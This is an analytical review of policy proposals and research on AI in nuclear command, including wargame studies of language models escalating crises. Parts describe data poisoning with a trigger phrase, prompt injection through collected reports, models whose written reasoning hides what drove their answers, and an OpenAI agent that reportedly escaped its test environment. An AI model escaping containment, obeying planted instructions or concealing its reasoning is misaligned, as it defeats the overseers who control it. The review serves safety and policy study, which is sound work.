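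He also wants states to study how auxiliary software could affect critical functions. For example, if a program that predicts when missile launchers will need repair wrongly reported that half of them were about to fail, a government in a crisis might conclude that it had to use its weapons soon or lose the chance.

### Agreement on the launch decision

Saltini infers from these sources that all five states reject complete automation of nuclear decisions. The inference is strongest for the United States, Britain and France, which had made public commitments to human control or oversight. For China and Russia it rests mainly on what experts wrote. The speakers in Vienna agreed with the conclusion but added that states interpret "human in the loop" differently.

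The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different situations. A president who spends ten minutes questioning officers about a warning is in the loop, and so is one who has thirty seconds to accept a computer's recommendation. A comment on Russia Matters' page about the study argues that a human in the loop guarantees nothing. It says the officer on duty will not help unless they can work out, as Stanislav Petrov did, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The comment puts more weight on how designers build the command network and what they assume about an attack.

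Saltini expects nuclear doctrine to shape how states use AI. A state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, would want AI mainly for warning and retaliation. One that might use them first would also want quick decision support for a limited strike. This is plausible, but the study's evidence does little to confirm it, because all five states were interested in much the same uses and any nuclear power would like better warning whatever its doctrine.

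### What happened in the tabletop exercises

The two exercises explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down if one side believed its adversary had put AI into nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools. The extra information could overwhelm the players, and many turned to traditional systems for warning and analysis. They were more willing to trust the software's advice when it matched what they already believed, so someone inclined to escalate would find an aggressive recommendation more convincing. Younger participants seemed readier to trust the software.

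Players also wanted to understand the reasoning behind a recommendation and to have a separate warning system that did not depend on the same data. In a real crisis they might get neither, because a system's reliability often becomes clear only afterwards.

These observations are useful as hypotheses. Saltini does not give the number or ages of the players, describe the scenarios in detail or report a comparison group without AI. Two or three confident young participants could have produced the apparent generation gap.

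### Which uses carry too much risk

Saltini's main contribution is a framework for deciding which uses of AI in nuclear command are too dangerous. The framework combines the risks of the model itself with the risks that come from where a state uses it.

The technological side has five measures: how well people can understand a model's reasoning, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability covers hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence), vulnerability to cyberattack, and whether people can keep the model's behaviour in line with their aims. Saltini worried most about large language models because they were versatile, opaque and often wrong.

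The integration side measures how much supervision the system gets, from light automation of a single task to full autonomy, and how much harm a failure could do:

| Impact of a failure | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication routes, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
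| Very high | Retaliating without human involvement |

A language model could therefore be tolerable for helping to run a training course, but would not be for advising on how to respond to an attack. A specialised model can also be too risky. Saltini gives the example of image recognition software for satellite pictures that is opaque and prone to detecting objects that are not there.

This approach improves on asking whether AI in general belongs in nuclear command, because it lets a government accept an AI program for maintenance without also accepting one that recommends a launch. But Saltini does not attach numbers to the measures or say what combination would make a use unacceptable, and leaves a scoring system for others to develop.

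The impact table also understates the risk of warning software. It rates the analysis of sensor data as moderate impact, yet Saltini warns elsewhere that one wrong output could present a natural phenomenon as a missile attack. The Soviet satellite system that raised the 1983 alarm made this error. It followed written rules, did one narrow job and left the decision to people, so the framework would probably have rated it fairly safe. A system's distance from the launch decision is a poor measure of its danger if the people making that decision rely on its output.

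Saltini argues that models bring new risks as they grow larger and perform better. People may indeed trust an impressive model too much, and a general-purpose one can fail in more ways. But better performance can also mean fewer errors, and the framework has no method for weighing these effects against each other.

### The moratorium

Saltini had already called for a moratorium in July 2023, in a commentary timed for an NPT meeting in Vienna. The November study applies the idea to language models and other advanced deep learning systems, and to the areas of nuclear command where integration is riskiest.

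The study and Saltini's summary on the ELN's website differ on when the moratorium would end. In the study, it lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved, while in the summary it lasts only until states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. The first condition could amount to a permanent ban, since researchers may never fully explain how a very large model works. Under the second, the moratorium could end after one successful negotiation, even if the models were as opaque as before.

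The proposal also lacks a means of verification. Saltini hopes the pause itself would prompt states to discuss one, but a government could hardly prove that a secret command system contained no language model. Even without inspections, a moratorium could have some value because it would give officials a reason to refuse a supplier or an impatient minister. States would have given up little by adopting one in 2023, when American officials themselves considered most commercial language models too immature for military use, but they would give up more as the models improve.

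The proposal covers only the P5, so it leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Starting with five states that already meet under the NPT is practical, but India and Pakistan have some of the shortest warning times anywhere.

### Talks among the five

For models with lower risks, Saltini recommends talks instead of a pause. Governments, above all the United States with China and with Russia, would discuss human control and the danger of relying too heavily on automation. Meanwhile, experts meeting unofficially would work on ways to supervise and test the systems. All five nuclear-weapon states would also describe in their NPT reports how they manage the risks of AI.

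Both Saltini and Shakirov propose "fear mapping", in which states list what worries them about each other's nuclear AI. Shakirov wants states to then analyse each fear and work out how to avoid the danger. This could be useful because states often react to capabilities a rival does not have. It requires little technical disclosure, although a government might not want to reveal which of its forces it considers vulnerable. Shakirov would also add AI to the P5's existing shared glossary of nuclear terms. This modest step might expose disagreements over what human control means.

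The most ambitious recommendation is a central laboratory where countries would test their AI applications together by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. Nuclear rivals are very unlikely to bring their command software there, because the others could soon exploit any flaw they found. More realistically, they could compare testing methods, which Saltini also suggests, or try those methods on commercial models that none of them uses in nuclear command.

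An article by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, suggests that support for binding rules is limited. Its author finds it hard to imagine external restrictions on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, but thinks states could lower the risk of unintended escalation by telling each other how they intend to use AI there.

### What the method could reveal

Saltini's summary says that the project established how nuclear-weapon states use AI in nuclear command and how they want to use it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because it comes from bibliographies and workshops. These show what people publish and what experts think and are willing to say, but not what software runs in command posts. Saltini concedes that official sources give few details and that states also keep secret the types of algorithm they intend to use.

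Saltini does not report interviewing officials. Interviews would have helped readers see who held which view and how widely, but they would not have solved the problem of secrecy. One advantage of the bibliographies over interviews is that other researchers can look up the sources and challenge how they were read, as with the Chinese proposals above.

American funding is a reason for caution, though the study shows no clear sign that the sponsor dictated its conclusions. The moratorium would have bound the United States too. But the study treats China and the United States unevenly. Saltini contrasts China's official support for peaceful AI with its rapid military modernisation, but she reports the American commitment to lawful and ethical use without contrasting it with the American interest in counterforce, which she has just described. The recommendation that the other states affirm human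 control also matched existing American policy.

The lack of an American bibliography may have mattered more than the money. For each of the other four states, a commissioned author surveyed the domestic debate, including its disagreements. The United States publishes the most, but it got a shorter treatment from an author who was also covering everything else.

### The same states in 2025 and 2026

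China's official position has moved furthest since the study. In 2023 Beijing had not said whether human control extended to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes this non-binding agreement but argues that it distracts from the harder problem that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in their information. A year earlier, Saltini had found that states hardly debated the effects of AI in such auxiliary systems.

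China has been no more open about its plans for nuclear command. SIPRI's February 2026 survey still had to draw on technical journals, media and industry reports. In Chinese technical journals, it found studies of American advances in generative AI. In a May policy brief, *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) reports that the Chinese military has set 2035 as a milestone for modernisation, with AI as one of its pillars. He cites a 2026 Chinese military article on how generative AI could strengthen armed forces, a subject largely absent from the literature he and Su reviewed in 2023.

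The American position has changed less. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton restated to the Senate the position Saltini had described, that the system would use more AI but people would still make the final decision. Britain and France had already promised human control by 2023, so the open question for them is what the software supporting that decision may do.

Russia remains the hardest to assess. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that Russia applies AI selectively, wherever it helps on the battlefield. This is far from the AI-enabled command structure that some Russian analysts imagined in 2023. But the finding comes from a conventional war, in which commanders can try a program and replace it within weeks if it fails.

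## The European Leadership Network on generative AI in nuclear decisions

Alice Saltini's 2023 study compared what five governments wanted from AI. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) asks whether the models are good enough to use in nuclear decisions. She wrote this short policy brief, with EU funding, for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks. The ELN republished it in February 2025 as her own view, since the ELN takes no positions as an institution.

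Saltini starts from four weaknesses of deep learning models, including large language models. The models are unreliable and opaque, attackers can manipulate them, and they may act against their users' intentions. She thinks nuclear decisions cannot depend on systems with these weaknesses, so she calls current models "unfit" for the nuclear domain. She still accepts some narrow uses, although "unfit" taken literally would rule out every function that shapes a nuclear decision, including intelligence summaries and lists of possible responses. She asks for thresholds to separate tolerable uses from intolerable ones, which should depend on how serious each weakness still is.

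Models have improved greatly since the brief appeared. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Models have improved more on some of the four weaknesses than on others.

### Fluent errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on patterns in its training data, and the software picks one. This procedure does not check whether the finished sentence is true, so a false statement can read as fluently as a true one. Saltini explains in a note that these false statements, called hallucinations, are not necessarily malfunctions, because the models are statistical and the world does not follow the smooth probabilities they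 learn. Image models can make the same kind of error.

This weakness has shrunk. In September 2025 *Why language models hallucinate* compared two OpenAI models on deliberately hard factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75 per cent of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and was wrong on 26 per cent. Both gave about the same share of right answers, so the newer model made fewer errors because it declined to guess. OpenAI's researchers attribute the older behaviour partly to the usual tests, which score a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

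Rare errors can still do harm, and staff are less prepared for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence staff receives 2,000 machine-written statements a day and checks 50 of them. If 5 per cent are wrong, the staff finds two or three errors every day and stays suspicious. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, it finds one about every 20 days, while about two false statements a day still enter the files. The staff is much better informed in the second case, but has less reason to stay suspicious.

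### Opacity

The largest models are opaque because each output depends on a great many of their billions or trillions of parameters at once. Saltini mentions mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, but says that such transparency currently reduces performance.

That is true of models designed to be simple enough to read. Mechanistic interpretability is different, because it examines a finished model and need not change it. Its main limit is that researchers can explain some of what happens inside a large model, but not most of it.

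Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. An officer could read these steps, but they are an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps in only 25 per cent of cases on average, and in those of DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Models now produce far more explanation than they did in 2023, but it may leave out what mattered. A plausible explanation that gives the wrong reasons could be worse than no explanation for an officer with ten minutes to judge a warning.

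### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

Saltini argues that AI can be attacked in ways that traditional systems cannot, and that defences are inadequate. She gives little detail, but two methods of attack matter most for language models.

One is data poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents planted in the training text were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. These models were small by current standards and gibberish is easy to notice, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could plant a subtle bias about missile movements.

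The other method, prompt injection, works on a model that has already been trained. The model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a document can act as an instruction. This flaw is a problem for intelligence work because rivals write much of what an intelligence service collects. A government that suspects its messages will be fed to a model can put instructions for it in some of them. Cutting the system off from the internet does not solve the problem, because it still has to take in the reports.

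Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describes a related threat to people. An attacker could use AI and commercial data, such as the traces left by mobile phones, to identify the staff of a nuclear force and send each of them a tailored, deceptive message that others might never see.

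### Aims the users did not intend

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and misalignment can arise when the model learns to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Saltini's example is a simulation in which language models tended to escalate, though she adds that the researchers used them "out of the box", without training them for the task. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave after a defence ministry had adapted and tested it.

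The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside systems.

A program that only summarises documents could not have done this, because it has no tools for breaking into anything. The danger from misalignment therefore depends heavily on what a military connects the model to. That danger has grown since Saltini wrote, as developers have turned models that produced text into agents that can carry out tasks.

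### From an intelligence summary to a leader's briefing

In 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote for the Arms Control Association about language models outside nuclear command. He considered them an underestimated risk because their output can feed indirectly into nuclear planning without anyone saying where it came from.

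An analyst asks a model to condense 300 overnight reports on a rival's missile forces. According to one report, a brigade may leave its base for an exercise next week, but the model writes in its summary that the brigade has left. The analyst checks a few other lines against the originals, finds them correct and passes the summary on.

Another program uses the summary to update a map, which shows the brigade as dispersed because its symbols can't express the summary's "may". A second office has run the same reports through the same model and received the same mistake. A staff officer compares the two products, finds that they agree, and writes in the leader's briefing that several sources indicate a dispersal of nuclear missiles. The officer doesn't say that software produced the claim, because nobody knows that anymore. The leader raises the alert level as a precaution. The rival notices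 and disperses its missiles, so the next morning's reports appear to confirm the original error.

Human analysts also drop qualifiers, and officials gave leaders bad briefings long before software could write them. But two copies of one model may well misread the same sentence in the same way at the same time, which two analysts are unlikely to do. A rival could also cause the error by planting a report. In this example, no AI is connected to a nuclear weapon, and a person approves every step.

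Militaries already use AI at the start of such a chain. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was focusing its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

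Shanahan returned to the question in September in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026). He said that newer models had made the risks worse, and that the most serious might come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, more than from any machine with authority over weapons. This is one former official's judgement, but it is consistent with what the Pentagon is buying.

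### How much failure a nuclear decision can absorb

Saltini's test for a safe use is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. The test applies to the whole system of machines and people, which can pass even if one component often fails. Warning networks have always contained parts that fail. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 passed without disaster partly because officers had radars that did not share the fault. Nuclear decisions can therefore tolerate an unreliable source only if someone can detect its errors in time.

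Saltini calls the models unfit but still accepts some uses. She thinks AI helps most in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight built in. It could sort the growing volume of sensor data, speed up the checks on a possible launch before leaders hear of it, find signs of launch preparations in satellite images, and perhaps distinguish one type of attack from another. An opaque image model would be very risky working alone in early warning, but it could be useful alongside an independent system if engineers had largely dealt with its hallucinations and security flaws.

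She also suggests that hallucinations could be an advantage in training and wargames because they produce unexpected scenarios. This is the least persuasive of the benefits, since designers can create surprises with a random number generator, and officers who practise against an adversary that behaves implausibly may learn the wrong lessons.

Others see greater benefits. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says AI could improve how American warning systems process, verify and present information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits for planning and predictive maintenance but insists on human judgement in critical decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* defends a restricted role for AI against what it regards as widespread alarm.

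The best reply to Saltini comes from the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, which compares the software with what a president has today. A president with only a few minutes to answer a warning cannot weigh many options, and a decision-support tool might allow a more careful comparison, including of the likely civilian casualties. The president would not have a team of advisers with hours to think, so the tool does not need to match one.

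It is the right comparison, and it shows that a flawed tool need not be worse than none. But it supports using a program that estimates the effects of a strike, which engineers can build and test years in advance and which need not be a language model. It doesn't show that a language model should help to judge whether the attack is real. A well-presented list of strikes may also steer a president towards choosing one of them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that menus written by algorithms will leave out more creative solutions. The list would have to include the option of waiting for better information.

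Redundant use lowers risk only if a ministry adds the new program to its existing checks, and the ministry will be tempted to save money by removing some of the old ones. Shaw and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose practice in essential tasks. Officers who no longer know how to read the raw data would be a poor backup.

Distrusting AI can also do damage. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), participants markedly discounted the output of AI decision-support tools. An officer who ignores the software when it correctly identifies a false alarm gains nothing from it. Saltini counts too little trust as a risk alongside automation bias, but neither she nor her critics can say which is more likely in a real crisis.

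### Disclosure and thresholds

The hypothetical briefing went wrong partly because nobody knew that a model had written the claim. In his 2025 article, Shanahan calls for explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This is the easiest of the proposed remedies to adopt, and a government could order it immediately. But people copy sentences without their labels, so the record of a claim's origin would have to stay attached to the data, even when the claim appears only as a symbol on a map. Shanahan also wants the armed forces to trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to set explicit limits on what agents may do. He expects it to be much harder to make an agent obey prohibitions than to make it carry out a task.

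Saltini recommends thresholds instead of the moratorium she proposed in 2023. Researchers would assess each use by criteria close to those of her 2023 framework, then trace how a failure could lead to escalation. This is more workable than a pause, because governments could keep the harmless uses. But the brief does not set the thresholds either. A government that wanted to use a model to summarise intelligence would not learn from the brief what error rate is acceptable or how many independent sources are enough.

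Saltini addresses the brief to the European Union. She wants the EU to commission this research, lead international discussion and bring AI into the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks. She suggested a working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference. Kimball notes that the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* addresses a similar proposal to the American government. It finds that researchers have written several reports on strategic stability but less on the basic faults of AI systems that such a framework would have to cover.

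### The Firebreaks project

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* is meant to supply the missing detail. The ELN is working on it with the Arms Control Association in Washington and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in California, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners consider existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", and blame this partly on the novelty of military AI and the secrecy of nuclear operations. They promise a menu of specific measures to prevent the worst harms. They think requiring a human to stay in the loop is necessary but cannot prevent every accident AI might cause.

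Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations first draft the measures. The partners then use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether the measures would be adequate in the United States. Finally, they ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The ELN's main task is to find those experts through its European network.

Starting with the United States is sensible, since it publishes the most about its system. But American command has features that others lack, including a single person with authority to launch and a rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. A measure designed around these may be of little use in Pakistan, where a collective body decides. The exercises can show whether officers would accept a safeguard and how they might bypass it, but not how often the software behind it would fail.

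The promised menu does not appear to be public yet, but its likely contents are emerging. In July 2026 Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, gave two examples while thanking the project's coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, for research. He said that warning algorithms should stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and that no AI-assisted software should select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun. In September Kimball added technical talks between states on automated firebreaks, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, and independent audits. The association's magazine ran two articles on the subject in November, one with nearly the same title as the project. The other, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into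 operational safeguards.

Physical disconnection is the easiest of these ideas to define and would require nuclear-armed states to give up the least, because they say they want a person between warning and launch anyway. The ban on target selection would require them to give up more, since finding and ranking targets is one of the things armed forces most want from AI. Neither measure would have stopped the false report about the missile brigade, because people passed it on, and a barrier between computers blocks only the commands and data sent between them.

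### The Rome Declaration

Kimball was speaking at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, a meeting of more than 200 people near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. The participants included laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and, according to Clarke, experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The meeting followed an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV and an assembly in Chicago a year earlier, where about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts issued the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) declaration on preventing nuclear war.

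The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also says that nuclear-armed states should lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions, move away from launch on warning, stop cyber operations against each other's nuclear command, and review how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI. Other parts deal with disarmament and a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI.

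The proposed treaty would ban reckless use of AI, but the declaration never defines recklessness. Every government would say that its own use is careful, so the ban would leave all of them free to continue. Negotiators would have to replace the term with a list of forbidden functions, which is roughly what Firebreaks has set out to write.

### Gryazin's proposals for time, reviews and barriers

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the ELN, responded on 27 July in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but would take years, and proposes starting with measures that states already know how to use. Nuclear weapons can eventually be eliminated, while AI is already built into intelligence, planning and cyber operations and will not go away, so the two need different instruments.

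Most of the proposals aim to restore time for making decisions. De-alerting does this most directly. If crews need a day to make a missile ready, no leader can launch it as soon as a warning arrives, and there is a day to discover that a report is false. Hotlines let leaders ask a rival what is happening. Regular contact between officers and advance notice of exercises make it less likely that they will need to ask. Gryazin wants states to test their hotlines regularly, set up new ones where none exist, and agree on procedures for incidents involving AI.

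One model is the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange military information and announce large exercises. States could begin a version for AI by voluntarily sharing their principles for human control and announcing exercises that use autonomous systems. This would cover conventional forces, and Gryazin does not expect anyone to disclose sensitive nuclear systems.

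These measures have a great advantage over proposals about the models themselves because they work whatever the software does. A slower posture protects against hallucinations, poisoned datasets and human mistakes, without requiring anyone to explain how a neural network works. But the measures are politically difficult. Critics of de-alerting have long objected that in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and each could interpret the other's preparations as an attack. Russia and the United States have declined to de-alert their missiles for decades, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

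Gryazin is more specific than the declaration about what human control requires. Decision makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This standard is useful because an exercise could test it. It would not be met if a leader received a claim that wasn't labeled as AI-generated, or received it too late to question it, even if the leader formally made the decision.

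Governments would do part of that testing through fail-safe reviews, which check whether safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use still work. Gryazin wants reviewers to ask whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, who is responsible for each function, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews across the whole command structure as the technology changes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, also calls for them in every nuclear-armed country. A state can carry out a review alone, without trusting a rival or revealing a secret. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret review was thorough, so it makes the state safer without doing much to reassure its adversaries.

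Gryazin argues that the OpenAI breach shows a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. Gryazin concludes that states should build several layers of barriers to keep an AI tool from reaching any data or function outside its authorised role. The inference is sound, because the test environment was itself a barrier and the agent got past it. Each fail-safe review would need to attack the barriers with current models, because a barrier that held against last year's agents may not hold against newer ones.

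## Simulated crises: how language models and people behave

A barrier of the kind Nikita Gryazin proposes can keep an AI tool out of systems it has no permission to use, but it doesn't affect the advice the tool gives to officers who may consult it. Researchers have tried to find out whether such advice would make a crisis worse, mostly through wargames, because nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons.

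The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The paper argues for using experimental wargames to study decision-support software. In these games, several groups play the same crisis, and the organisers change one thing between groups.

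Ideally, an exercise would give some groups advice from a model and others none. Alice Saltini reported no such comparison for the network's 2023 exercises, so nobody can say whether the software changed a decision. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a stricter design. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. This design tests fear of a rival's software rather than trust in one's own.

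Many of the experiments behind the claim that AI would escalate a crisis have no human players at all. Language models take every part.

### Eight nations and one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations, named after colours and given simplified versions of real states' histories and aims. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. A nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and could send any number of messages. A second model summarised the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three opening scenarios (neutral, after an invasion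 and after a cyberattack).

The team scored each action for escalation: −2 for a conciliatory step, 0 for routine business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The scores follow the formula 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 to 6. These weights are a judgement about relative harm, and the team also tried two other scales.

No model reduced tensions over the 14 days to a statistically significant degree, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. In the neutral opening, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent (the paper mistakenly gives 256 per cent). In most combinations of model and opening, the change in score from start to end was small enough to be due to chance.

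Nuclear use was rarer than the study's reputation suggests. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it in any of the three opening scenarios, and it made up about 0.2 per cent of actions or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For GPT-4-Base the figure was about 7 per cent, and the model once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." OpenAI had not trained GPT-4-Base to follow instructions or avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately because it did not represent the products people use. All five models are now several generations old, so the rates are only of historical interest.

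### A comparison without human players

In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer write that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants in a 2024 study of fictional nuclear escalation scenarios. The study they cite, by Rivera and colleagues, had no human participants, and none of its scenarios began with a nuclear crisis. Rivera and colleagues remark that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but they take this from earlier research and made no comparison of their own.

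*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models responded to a simulated US-China crisis. 214 national security specialists played the game in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommend rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then plan a response after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

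These results don't support SIPRI's sentence either. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the people did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Compared with the human teams, all three models more strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often used the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when its briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The game had no nuclear options, so its results aren't direct evidence about nuclear use.

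The models were poor at imitating a discussion. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. Human committees can fall into groupthink too, but pacifists would probably choose differently from sociopaths.

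Like SIPRI, Payne (2026) overstates this research. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that Lamparth and colleagues found the models significantly more aggressive than people, but they write in their abstract only that the responses "can be more aggressive".

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame with the opposite result. In December 2023, two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI, each faced a China played by people. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The National Security Institute still had concerns about the AI's reliability and wanted more such games. A single wargame is not enough to show whether AI calms or inflames a crisis.

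### Newer models with nuclear arsenals

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the cold war rivals. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

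At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and Claude in 86 per cent. Nuclear moves seldom worked as deterrents, as the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

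All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more between scenarios than any other model's. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used them in every game. Payne suspects that safety training had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome. But each deadline belonged to a particular story, such as a feared first strike or a regime fighting to survive, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that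 of the story. Researchers should test this by running the same scenario with and without a deadline, because leaders warned of incoming missiles would have very little time to decide.

### GPT-5.2 in three experiments

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to one decision. Nine models advised a state whose rival had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike was certain to win and could not bring retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Five of the models chose to strike in most or all runs, whatever the language of the prompt.

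Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also included an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Touchent connects the difference between the languages with the way Japanese writing treats the atomic bombings, which is plausible but untested. The effect of the instruction to reason in English is more worrying for anyone hoping to predict a model's advice, because it more than doubled the launch rate without adding any strategic content.

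*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. It could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening it in between 8 and 22 per cent.

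GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower for up to 40 turns | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a superpower against the clock | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that can strike without retaliation | Every run |

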